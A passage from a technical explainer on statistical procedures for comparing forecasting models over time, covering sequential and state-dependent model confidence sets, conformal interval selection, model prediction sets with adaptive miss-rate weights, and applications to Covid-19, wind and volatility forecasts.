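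Both steps delay exclusion, but the delay grows slowly with the number of candidates because the evidence compounds. Suppose there are 49 models, and model i trails only one of them, by the steady 0.2. If the evidence from its other rivals is close to zero, the average reaches 10 only when the evidence from that pair reaches 480, which takes 65 periods instead of 25. In the worst case for the second adjustment, that evidence must reach 23,520, which takes 106 periods.

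For the two targets based on averages, the simple product is not valid, because a model may be worse in some periods without violating the hypothesis. Arnold and colleagues use this formula instead:

evidence = exp(λ × S − κ × V)

S is the sum of the loss differences so far, and V is the sum of their squared deviations from a prediction made before each outcome. The penalty κ depends on the bound and the stake, which stays fixed throughout.

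For the models that are best on average so far, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, exclude a model whenever the evidence that it is worse than at least one rival reaches m(m − 1)/α, where m is the number of candidates. If the model later improves, that evidence may drop below the threshold, and the model then returns to the set. The other two targets do not change, so the analyst can leave a model out permanently without losing coverage.

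### How the sets performed in simulations

Arnold and colleagues applied 90 per cent sequential sets to the 49 forecasters over 1,000 periods and repeated the simulation 1,000 times. In one version, the ideal forecaster was ideal in every period, and the sets were meant to contain the model that was best in every period. In the other, this forecaster was biased and too uncertain in every seventh period, and the sets were meant to contain the model that was best on average at every date.

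| Version | Average size after 1,000 periods | Runs that kept the ideal forecaster throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Always ideal | 8.41 | 100% |
| Ideal except on Sundays | 9.95 | 100% |

The procedure therefore removed about four-fifths of the candidates without an error. Its coverage was well above the guaranteed 90 per cent, which suggests that the sets are larger than necessary. Arnold and colleagues do not expect to make them much smaller while they merge evidence in this way, because no other symmetric method of merging is substantially better than averaging. These designs have only one best model, so the second adjustment can be dropped, but doing so made the sets only slightly smaller.

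Rerunning the 2011 procedure at every period generally produced smaller sets than the sequential method, partly because it excluded the best forecaster too often.

### Forecasts of Covid-19 deaths

Arnold and colleagues then used one-week-ahead forecasts of Covid-19 deaths in the United States from June 2020 to March 2024. A public repository held forecasts from 69 models, but many had gaps or used different weekdays, so only six were directly comparable. These were a naive baseline built around the latest weekly figure, two epidemiological models (PSI-draft and MOBS-gleam), a neural network (GT-deep), and two combinations of other models' forecasts.

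They scored each model on the logarithm of its predicted quantiles and took the models that were best in every period as the target. By the end, the 90 per cent sets had excluded three of the six models at the 10, 30 and 50 per cent quantiles and two at the 70 per cent quantile. Two combinations, one of all the models and one of only the ten that had recently done best, stayed in the set at all four quantiles, so the sets did not show which was better.

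PSI-draft left the sets before the naive baseline did. Arnold and colleagues estimate that a health agency using the method during the pandemic would probably have dropped MOBS-gleam by about the end of 2021. The agency would not have needed to fix an evaluation date in advance.

The result depends on the choice of target. If no model was best in every week, the target is empty and the coverage guarantee gives no information about the surviving models. Arnold and colleagues expected the combinations to be consistently better because they draw on the other models' information, so they chose this target. Each of the four sets has its own guarantee, so the probability that all four are right may be lower than 90 per cent.

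### Forecasts of wind gusts

The second application compared nine ways of forecasting wind gusts at 166 German weather stations. One was the weather service's collection of simulated scenarios, and the other eight corrected its systematic errors with statistical methods or neural networks. These eight were trained on data through 2015, and the evaluation ran from 2016 to 2023. The weather service changed its underlying model substantially in 2017, 2018 and 2021, so a correction that worked well at first could work less well later.

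Here the target was the group of methods that had performed best on average so far. When Arnold and colleagues averaged the losses over all stations, only two neural networks stayed in the set throughout. The others dropped out one after another, starting with the uncorrected forecasts, and none returned.

Results varied more when each station had its own set. At 56 stations, methods left the set and almost never came back. At another 55, some methods returned after a long absence, often after the 2021 update. At a lighthouse near Kiel, for example, three methods were absent for long periods and later became competitive again. At the remaining 55 stations, at least one method repeatedly left and re-entered the set.

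A method returns to the set when the evidence against it falls below the threshold, which is 720 for nine methods and a 90 per cent set. Its return does not show that it has become the best. Repeated exits and entries may only mean that the evidence stayed close to 720. Up to about 17 of the 166 separate 90 per cent sequences could also exclude a best method at some date.

### The price of checking at any time

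Suppose the loss difference between two models has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the gap is 0.1 standard deviations. An analyst who tests once, at a date fixed in advance, needs 164 periods for the worse model's expected shortfall to reach the 10 per cent critical value of 1.28 standard errors. With a stake of 0.5, which is close to the best possible here, the evidence reaches 10 after about 460 periods, even before any adjustment for multiple models. The formula for average-based targets takes about 1,000 periods with the same bound and the default stake. With monthly data, these periods amount to about 14, 38 and 83 years.

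The second limitation is that the loss differences must be bounded. If two forecasts of inflation are 3.0 and 3.4 per cent, their absolute errors can never differ by more than 0.4, whatever inflation turns out to be. The difference in squared error has no such limit. If inflation is 10 per cent, the squared errors are 49 and 43.56, a difference of 5.44, and the difference grows as inflation rises further. The basic method therefore does not cover squared error, which Hansen and colleagues used for inflation.

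An analyst can still use squared error by making an assumption about how often extreme differences occur. Arnold and colleagues tried this with nine forecasters whose errors were normal with known variances. The 90 per cent sets never excluded the best forecaster and ended with 4.06 models on average. With real forecasts, the analyst would have to justify the assumption.

For average-based targets, the bound must also be the same in every period. Arnold and colleagues achieve this by dividing each difference by the largest difference that day's two forecasts could produce. This scaling can change which model is best.

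Dividing each day's score difference by its largest possible value can change which forecaster is better on average. Consider a forecaster who is ideal except on Sundays, when its errors add about 0.026 to its expected CRPS. A rival with no bias and a variance of 1.2 instead of 1 adds only about 0.001 every day, or 0.009 a week, so on the raw scores the rival is better on average from the first Sunday on. The largest possible difference between the two is about 0.33 on Sundays but only 0.05 on other days. Dividing by these values gives the other six days more weight, and the forecaster who is ideal except on Sundays is then better on average. Arnold and colleagues' description of it as the best on average therefore holds for the scaled losses but not for the raw ones.

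*An exploration of sequential Bayesian variable selection* (2025) applies sequential sets outside forecasting, to choose variables as data accumulate with some values missing. It reports that the sets can make the Bayesian results more stable.

### Sets that depend on the current state

Sequential sets allow the ranking to change over time but do not show why it changes. Bauer and Kazak consider rankings that depend on an observable state, such as whether the market is calm or stressed. They split the record by the state at the time of each forecast and apply the procedure of Hansen and colleagues, with the T_max statistic, to each part, which gives one set per state.

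Their simulation used ten methods that were equally good overall, but the best method in one state was the worst in the other. The ordinary set rarely excluded any of them, whereas the sets for each state became smaller as the differences between methods in that state grew and as the record lengthened from 150 to 1,000 periods.

The alternative to testing each state separately is to test jointly whether the methods differ in any state and, if they do, pick the one with the lower average loss in each state. Bauer and Kazak compared the two approaches for two methods, 500 periods and two equally likely states. In one state, the methods' average losses differed by 0.4 and each loss had a standard deviation of 1. In the other, the methods were equally good. The joint test found a difference in 80 per cent of records, and the rule then always dropped one of the two equally good methods in the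 second state. Separate tests dropped one of them in 5 per cent of records. They also detected the real difference more often, in 88 per cent of records.

The joint test can be more powerful when the methods differ by a large amount in both states. When they differed by 0.3 in opposite directions in the two states, the joint test rejected in 86 per cent of records, while each separate test rejected in about 66 per cent.

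Splitting the record reduces power in rare states. When the state with the gap of 0.4 occurred in only a fifth of the periods, the separate test detected the gap in 52 per cent of records. This is a problem for banks, because risk models matter most in crises, which are rare.

In the study of expected shortfall forecasts described earlier, Bauer and Kazak defined stress as the 252 days when a risk factor, such as exchange rates or commodity prices, was most severe. The selected models differed between risk factors and between stocks, but the sets never included the models based on extreme value theory. The theory assumes that the state is known when the forecast is made, but a bank can identify the 252 most severe days only afterwards.

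The guarantee for these sets is also weaker than the sequential one, because it covers a single analysis and holds only as the number of periods in each state grows. A bank that recomputed the sets every month would therefore face the same accumulation of errors as before. The loss differences need not be stationary, but the ranking within each state must not change.

### Methods that must also meet a coverage requirement

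Some forecasts are intervals, such as a range that should contain tomorrow's electricity price 95 per cent of the time. A narrower interval is more useful, but only if it contains the outcome often enough. Li and Zhu compare conformal methods, which set the width of an interval from past forecast errors. They define the best method as the one with the smallest average width among those that meet the coverage requirement. They average both width and coverage from the start of the record to the present, so the best method can change as data arrive.

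The widths are known exactly, because each method issues its interval before the outcome. Only the miss rates, the shares of outcomes that fall outside the intervals, are uncertain. Li and Zhu calculate a range for each method's average miss rate, and with probability at least 1 − α all the ranges are right at all dates. Suppose the permitted miss rate is 5 per cent:

| Method | Average width | Range for the miss rate | Coverage status | In the set? |
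|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 8 to 11% | ruled out | no |
| B | 3.6 | 3.5 to 6% | possible | yes |
| C | 4.0 | 3 to 4.8% | certified | yes |
| D | 4.5 | 1 to 3% | certified | no |

Method A misses too often. Method D meets the requirement but is wider than C, which also meets it. Method B is the best if its true miss rate is 5 per cent or less, and C is the best otherwise, so the set contains both. A method can therefore be in the set without meeting the requirement.

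If a narrow method's true miss rate is exactly at the 5 per cent limit, any procedure with this guarantee has a probability of at most α of ever excluding a wider method that always covers the outcome. If the narrow method's miss rate is below the limit, exclusion is possible but may take a long time. With a 90 per cent guarantee, the analyst needs at least 360 periods to have a 90 per cent chance of excluding the wider method if the narrow method's true miss rate is 3 per cent, and at least 1,560 if it is 4 per cent. Li and Zhu suggest allowing a small tolerance, fixed in advance, which makes it possible to certify methods that meet the original limit exactly.

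The simulations used 1,000 records of 3,000 periods in each of three settings: a stable one, one with a sudden change in volatility and one with a gradual change. The set contained the best method at every date in at least 99.9 per cent of records, even at the 75 per cent confidence level, so these sets are conservative too. After the best method changed, a sequential set based on a single score, which combines width with a penalty for misses, tended to keep methods with too many misses for longer.

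Li and Zhu also applied the method to electricity prices, electricity demand, weather and wind power. On all four data sets, the procedure excluded one method with high coverage because its intervals were wider than those of a certified competitor. On three of them, a method that had left the set later returned. The true best method is unknown for these data, so the applications show how the sets behave but cannot confirm the sets' coverage.

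## How can a set cover the model that will be best in the next period?

A forecaster who must publish a figure for next month may care more about which model will come closest that month than about which has the lowest expected loss. Li and Zheng designed the model prediction set for this purpose. Its target is the next-period winner, the candidate with the lowest loss in the coming period. Li and Zhu call this the "empirically best" model because the realized losses determine it.

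The winner is random, so more data do not remove the uncertainty about it. A long weather record gives a precise estimate of the average July temperature, but tomorrow's temperature still varies. The same holds for two models. Suppose model A is truly better than model B and their loss difference follows a normal distribution. A then has the lower loss in this share of periods:

| True gap, in standard deviations of the loss difference | Share of periods that A wins |
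|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 54% |
| 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.84 | 80% |
| 1 | 84% |

With a gap of 0.1 and 1,300 periods, a model confidence set usually contains only A, as an earlier example showed. This is correct if the aim is to find the model that is better on average, but A will win only 54 per cent of future periods. To contain the winner in 80 per cent of periods, a set must include both models more than half the time, however long the record is.

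### What the procedure promises

The user chooses a target miss rate, where a miss is a period in which the set does not contain the winner. Li and Zheng use 20 per cent. Over the first T periods, the procedure ensures that

number of misses / T ≤ 0.20 + a constant / T

The constant depends on the settings. The inequality holds for every possible sequence of losses, so the losses need not be stationary or independent, and the models may improve, deteriorate or change rank. It limits a count and involves no probability.

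This guarantee differs from the sequential one, which limits the probability that any set in the whole sequence is wrong. Over ten years of monthly forecasts, Li and Zheng's settings allow up to 27 of the 120 sets to leave out that month's best model, and these misses can fall in any months.

The procedure needs every candidate's loss in every period, because the best model may be outside the current set. Excluded models therefore have to keep producing forecasts, and they can return to the set at any time.

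### One period of the procedure

Each period has four steps:

1. From the past losses, compute model confidence sets at a grid of levels α. At α = 0 the set contains every candidate, and higher levels give smaller sets. The grid stops at 0.95.
2. Choose one of these levels by weighing the size of the set against the estimated risk of a miss, and publish the set.
3. When the outcome arrives, find the winner and record the highest level on the grid at which the set would still have included it.
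4. Increase the weight on misses if the published set missed the winner, and reduce it otherwise.

The level recorded in step 3 is the winner's MCS p-value, rounded down to the grid. If that level was 0.30, a published set at level 0.20 contained the winner, and one at 0.40 would have missed it. One run of the elimination procedure gives the sets at every level, and each set lies inside those at lower levels.

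The recorded levels show how strict the analyst could have been in the past. If a fifth of them are below 0.12, always using α = 0.12 would have missed the winner in a fifth of those periods. The procedure adjusts α until misses are about as frequent as intended, so α no longer has its usual meaning as an error probability. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced this kind of feedback for prediction intervals in 2021 as adaptive conformal inference (ACI).

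The weighing in step 2 resembles a method for intervals by Yang, Candès and Lei (2024), in *Bellman Conformal Inference*, who minimize a combination of interval length and misses. With set size in place of length, a target of 20 per cent and a plan that covers only the next period, the cost of level α is

cost(α) = number of models in the set + 0.8 × w × F(α)

Here w is the current weight on misses and F(α) is the share of past periods whose recorded level was below α. The factor 0.8 is the value of a miss, 1, minus the target of 0.2. A higher weight favours larger sets.

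### Updating the weight

Li and Zheng start the weight at 1,000, with a maximum of 2,000 and a step of 400. After each period,

new weight = old weight + 400 × (miss − 0.2)

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. A miss therefore adds 320 and a hit subtracts 80. Once the weight reaches 2,000, the procedure ignores the cost and publishes the full list, which always contains the winner.

Each miss adds 320 to the weight, so four in a row take it from 1,000 to 2,280. The next four sets are the full list, and the weight falls by 80 after each, to 1,960. If the following set misses, the weight returns to 2,280 and four more full lists follow. Even if every set that could miss did miss, the procedure would settle into one miss every five periods.

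This also leads to a proof of the bound. Let M be the number of misses in the first T periods. Adding up the updates gives

weight after T periods = 1,000 + 400 × (M − 0.2T)

A miss can happen only when the weight is below 2,000, so the weight is below 2,320 after a miss. A hit lowers the weight, so it never reaches 2,320. Therefore M − 0.2T is less than 1,320/400 = 3.3, and the miss rate M/T is less than 0.2 + 3.3/T.

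Li and Zheng's bound for these settings is 6/T. It does not depend on the starting weight because it allows for the widest possible swing, from −80 to 2,320, which is six steps of 400. The two bounds are 26 and 23.3 per cent after 100 periods, and 20.3 and 20.2 per cent after 2,000.

The proof does not depend on the quality of the model confidence sets, so the guarantee would hold even if the analyst ranked the models at random, provided the procedure still published the full list when the weight reached the maximum. A good ranking only makes the sets smaller.

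The step controls how quickly the procedure reacts. With a maximum weight of 2,000 and a start of 1,000, other steps give these results:

| Step | Bound on the excess miss rate | Misses in a row that force the full list | Hits in a row that bring the weight to zero or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21/T | 13 | 50 |
| 200 | 11/T | 7 | 25 |
| 400 | 6/T | 4 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 3/T | 2 | 5 |

A large step gives a tighter bound, but it also makes the set depend heavily on the last few outcomes.

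### When the same model keeps winning

Li and Zheng state that the miss rate must be within 6/T of 20 per cent, above or below. The upper bound follows from the argument above. The lower bound seems to need a further condition, because a model confidence set is never empty: at every level it contains the last model left in the elimination.

If this survivor wins every period, no set ever misses and the miss rate is zero. After more than 30 periods, zero is more than 6/T away from 20 per cent, so the two-sided statement fails.

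The theorem of Yang and colleagues has the same form. With a step equal to c times the maximum weight, the miss rate over K periods is within (1 + c)/(cK) of the target, which is 6/K for c = 0.2. Their proof limits how far the weight can fall by choosing level 1 whenever the weight is negative and counting the result as a miss, which works if the interval at level 1 is empty. The 2024 version assumed only that the intervals are nested and that the interval at level 0 contains every possible outcome. A 2026 revision added the assumption that the interval at level 1 is empty. Li and Zheng check the first two assumptions in their proof, but their sets cannot meet the third.

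Missing less often than the target does no harm by itself, since a set that contains one model and is always right is the best possible result. But the weight falls by 80 with every hit and has no lower limit, so a long run of hits can delay the response to a later change. After 100 hits in a row, the weight has fallen from 1,000 to −7,000. If a different model then starts to win, the sets can miss up to 29 times in a row before the weight passes 2,000 and the full list appears. The total number of misses over the 129 periods would still be within the bound, even though the last 29 sets all missed. In practice the run would probably be shorter, since the new winner's better record would eventually bring it into the small sets.

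The theorem for intervals holds for any stretch of consecutive periods, but the argument for model sets limits misses only when they are counted from the start of the record. Keeping the weight from falling below −80 would fix this. The floor can only raise the weight, so the upper bound still holds, and any stretch of K periods would contain at most 0.2K + 6 misses. Publishing an empty set whenever the weight is negative would instead restore the two-sided theorem, but only by deliberately creating misses.

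### How the weights affect the size of the sets

The bound depends on the ratio of the maximum weight to the step, not on their scale. The scale still matters for the size of the sets, because the cost compares the weight with a number of models. Suppose that ten candidates have produced the set sizes and past miss shares below. The last four columns give the cost of each level at different weights, using the formula above:

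| Level | Models in the set | Past miss share | Weight 1,000 | Weight 120 | Weight 40 | Weight −40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.05 | 7 | 2% | 23.0 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6% | 53.0 | 10.8 | 6.9 | 3.1 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 25% | 203.0 | 27.0 | 11.0 | −5.0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 55% | 441.0 | 53.8 | 18.6 | −16.6 |

The optimal set is the full list at a weight of 1,000, seven models at 120, five at 40 and one at −40. The three-model set is never optimal, because the weight moves in steps of 80 and skips the narrow range where it would be.

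If each period's winner were drawn independently of the past, according to the shares in the table, this procedure would publish all ten models in about 29 per cent of periods, seven in 18 per cent, five in 19 per cent and one in 34 per cent. In the long run it would miss the winner in exactly 20 per cent of periods, and its sets would contain 5.5 models on average. An analyst who alternated between levels 0.25 and 0.50 in the right proportion would also miss the winner in 20 per cent of periods, but with sets averaging 3.5 models.

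Dividing the maximum, the step and the starting weight by 100 would leave the bound at 6/T. In this example, the procedure would then choose three models at weights between about 8 and 13, and five at weights between 13 and 20. Analysts who use a cost function of this form should therefore match the scale of the weights to the number of candidates.

Weighing length against misses has worked well for prediction intervals. Yang and colleagues compared their method, which does this, with ACI on seven daily series: the returns and volatility of three technology shares, and the popularity of a Google search term. Both methods missed close to the intended 10 per cent of outcomes. With a fast step, ACI produced infinite intervals, the counterpart of a set that lists every model, on between 1.75 and 9.79 per cent of days. Their method produced none, and its intervals were on average between 1 and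 17 per cent shorter in all seven series, even though the averages left out ACI's infinite intervals.

The gains were largest when the original intervals were badly calibrated. For volatility, a standard model already gave intervals with about the right coverage, and the improvement was 1 to 3 per cent.

### Simulations, oil temperature and the VIX

Li and Zheng tested model prediction sets in three simulated designs, each with ten candidate models and 2,000 periods. They also tested them on two real series, the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and the VIX, an index of the US stock market volatility implied by option prices. They conclude that the method "reliably and efficiently identifies optimal models under nonstationarity" and that it often produces small sets.

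Coverage in such experiments is little evidence of the method's merits. Over 2,000 periods, the update allows at most 403 misses when it starts from a weight of 1,000, compared with a target of 400. A correct program will therefore miss in at most about 20 per cent of periods, whatever the models or the data. The size of the sets is the informative result, because the theorem does not limit it.

Li and Zheng also applied the 2011 procedure to the VIX, and it kept all ten models throughout. Those sets always contained the next period's best model, but they didn't help the forecaster choose a model. Model prediction sets can be smaller because the user accepts that the set will miss the best model in one period out of five.

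The comparison does not show that the 2011 procedure failed, because that procedure has a different target and keeps every model that the data cannot distinguish from the best. It also requires stationarity, which may not hold for a volatility index over a long period. With a long, stable record, the comparison could have the opposite result, because the 2011 set could shrink to a single model that often is not the best in the next period.

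Li and Zheng report that one update took 25.6 seconds on 128 processor cores, or about 55 minutes of computing time on a single core. With all 128 cores, an evaluation over 2,000 periods takes about 14 hours. On similar hardware, updates are fast enough for daily or monthly forecasts but too slow for forecasts that change every few seconds, and repeated simulations take a long time.

### Meeting the target without learning anything

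An analyst could meet the 20 per cent target for misses without using any data, by publishing the full list of models in four periods out of five and one arbitrary model in the fifth. At most a fifth of the sets could then miss the best model. With ten candidates, the sets would contain 8.2 models on average.

The same trick works for prediction intervals. Bhatnagar and colleagues (2023) describe a rule in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* that issues the widest possible interval in a share 1 − α of periods and the narrowest in the rest. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar rule as a baseline, which spaces the infinite and empty intervals evenly so that the coverage error returns to zero at the end of every cycle. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) conclude in *Optimal training-conditional regret for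 online conformal prediction* that long-run coverage alone guarantees neither informative sets nor reliable coverage at any individual time.

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose judging such rules by their regret, which is the total loss of the published intervals minus that of the best fixed width chosen in hindsight. The loss penalizes intervals that are too narrow or wider than necessary. If the outcomes always fall halfway between the two extremes, the regret of the rule that ignores the data grows in proportion to the number of periods. The regret of a rule that learns should grow more slowly. For model sets, a simpler check is to report the average set size beside the miss rate and compare that size with the 8.2 models of the rule that ignores the data.

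How far below 8.2 a method can go depends on how predictable the winner is. If the winner is pure chance among ten models, a set of k models chosen in advance contains it with probability k/10. Any method then needs about eight models on average for 80 per cent coverage. If the chances of winning are unequal but constant, the smallest possible average size is as follows:

| Chances of winning | Smallest average size for 80% coverage |
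|---|---|
| Ten models at 10% each | 8 |
| One at 40%, one at 20%, eight at 5% | 6 |
| One at 60%, nine at 4.4% | 5.5 |
| One at 80%, nine at 2.2% | 1 |

In the third row, the analyst would alternate between sets of five and six models. A method can do better than these figures only if past losses help predict which model will win in a particular period. For example, one model might do well in turbulent months and another in calm ones. Large model prediction sets may therefore mean that the winner is unpredictable, not that the method works badly.

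### Small sets are not more reliable

Li and Zheng also pick out what they call quality sets, each the smallest of the latest 20 sets. The theorem covers the whole sequence of sets and gives no guarantee for a set selected from it, even though a small set is easy to interpret and seems to show clearly which models suit current conditions.

If the best of ten models is picked at random each period, a procedure could reach 80 per cent coverage by publishing all ten models in seven periods out of nine and a single model in the other two. The full lists always contain the best model, and the single-model sets contain it 10 per cent of the time. If the single-model sets appear at random times, the smallest of the latest 20 sets will have only one model in over 99 per cent of cases. An analyst who looks only at that smallest set would almost always see one model, which would have a 10 per cent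 chance of being the best in the next period.

Small sets may contain the winner much more often than this when one model dominates for a while. An analyst can check this by calculating the miss rate separately for each set size. In the earlier example with costs, overall coverage was 80 per cent, but sets of seven models contained the winner 98 per cent of the time and sets of one model only 45 per cent.

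Selecting by size is risky because size and coverage are linked. The procedure produces its smallest sets after a run of hits, when the low weight reduces the penalty for a miss. A small set may therefore reflect only the reduced penalty.

### Coverage in a particular period

Even in a stable environment, this kind of feedback can make the coverage probability at individual dates keep returning close to 0 and close to 1 forever, although the long-run average is correct. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved this in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* for prediction intervals whose threshold is raised after each miss and lowered after each hit.

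If the step stays constant, the threshold moves by at least a fixed amount after every observation, so it cannot stay at the right value. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the steps shrink as the record grows. If the data are independent and come from one distribution, the threshold then converges to the right value, and the coverage at each date converges to its target. However, the bound on the long-run miss rate is looser, and that rate takes longer to come down to its target.

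Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, worked out how much of this price is unavoidable. They consider methods whose long-run coverage differs from the target by at most a constant times T^(−β) on every possible sequence. They compare each method with an ideal one that knows the distribution of the data and has exactly the right coverage probability at every date. Then they count the periods in which the outcome falls inside one method's set and outside the other's. When the data are in fact independent and stable, the smallest number of such disagreements that a method can guarantee grows in proportion to

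T^max(1/2, β)

Up to β = 1/2, the restriction does not increase the rate at which disagreements grow, because learning the distribution already causes disagreements in proportion to √T. Above 1/2, the restriction determines the growth rate. At β = 1, which corresponds to a bound such as 6/T in both directions, disagreements occur in a fixed share of all periods, however long the record.

A method with exactly an 80 per cent chance of covering the winner in each of 2,000 independent periods would miss it 400 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 18. It would miss more than 403 times in about 42 per cent of runs. A method that never exceeds 403 misses must therefore enlarge its sets after a stretch of bad luck, even when nothing about the models has changed.

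This drawback arises only if the miss rate must stay close to the target from both above and below. According to Gui and colleagues, when the two restrictions differ, the weaker one determines the size of the drawback. A method that only has to avoid too many misses can aim for slightly more than 80 per cent coverage and rarely needs to intervene, which is another reason to prefer a one-sided guarantee for model prediction sets. An analyst could aim for 82 per cent and use the full list of models only when the number of misses comes close to its limit.

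To measure the problem directly, Liang and colleagues take the probability that each period's set covers the outcome, given everything known beforehand, and calculate its distance from the target. Ideally, the average distance is zero. It is 0.32 for a rule that issues the full list four times in five and an empty set otherwise, and about 0.24 in the earlier example with costs.

Their own method monitors the data for signs of change and, when it finds one, recalibrates on the observations since then. It almost achieves the smallest possible total distance when the distribution changes abruptly a few times or drifts smoothly. However, they assume that the observations are independent, a stricter condition than any Li and Zheng require. These results also concern prediction intervals, so applying them to sets of models would take further work.

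### When the winner is known only later

The update assumes that the analyst learns which model won before publishing the next set. For a twelve-month-ahead inflation forecast, the winner is known only after a year, and by then the analyst has published eleven more sets. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (Wang and Hyndman, 2026) handles this delay for prediction intervals. For forecasts h periods ahead, its update uses the latest available result, from the interval issued h periods earlier, and still ensures that the long-run coverage at each horizon is at least the target.

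The same reasoning can be applied to Li and Zheng's weight. With a delay of h periods, the procedure may not yet know about a run of misses when the weight passes 2,000. The weight could therefore rise to 2,000 + 320h, and the excess miss rate is at most

(2.5 + 0.8h) / T

For one-month-ahead forecasts the bound is 3.3/T, as before. For twelve-month-ahead forecasts it is 12.1/T, so up to 36 of the first 120 sets (30 per cent) could miss the winner. A smaller step would reduce the effect of the delay on the weight but would also loosen the bound.

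Wang and Hyndman stress that their guarantee concerns coverage averaged over time at each horizon, not coverage at all horizons at once or on any particular forecast date. If an analyst publishes one set for the next month and another for the next year, each with 80 per cent coverage, both sets may contain the best model for their horizon only 60 per cent of the time.

### Frequent winners and expected loss

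The model most likely to be best in the next period can have a higher expected loss than another model. Suppose model B's loss is 0.1 lower than model A's in 85 per cent of periods and 1.0 higher in the rest. A set that always contains only B covers the best model 85 per cent of the time, which is above the target, but a forecaster who followed it would have an expected loss 0.065 higher than one who always used A.

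Forecasts of rare losses are an extreme case. In Bauer's example, a model that assumed normal returns scored slightly better than the true model on every ordinary day, so a set containing only that model would include the better of the two on more than 98 per cent of days. A set of value-at-risk models can therefore contain the next day's best model 80 per cent of the time without ever including the true model.

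An analyst can reduce this problem by defining the loss over a longer period, such as the average loss over the next 50 periods. B's occasional large losses then usually outweigh its frequent small gains. In the example, with independent periods, B has the lower average only if it loses badly at most four times, which has a probability of about 0.11. However, the analyst learns the winner only after all 50 periods have passed.
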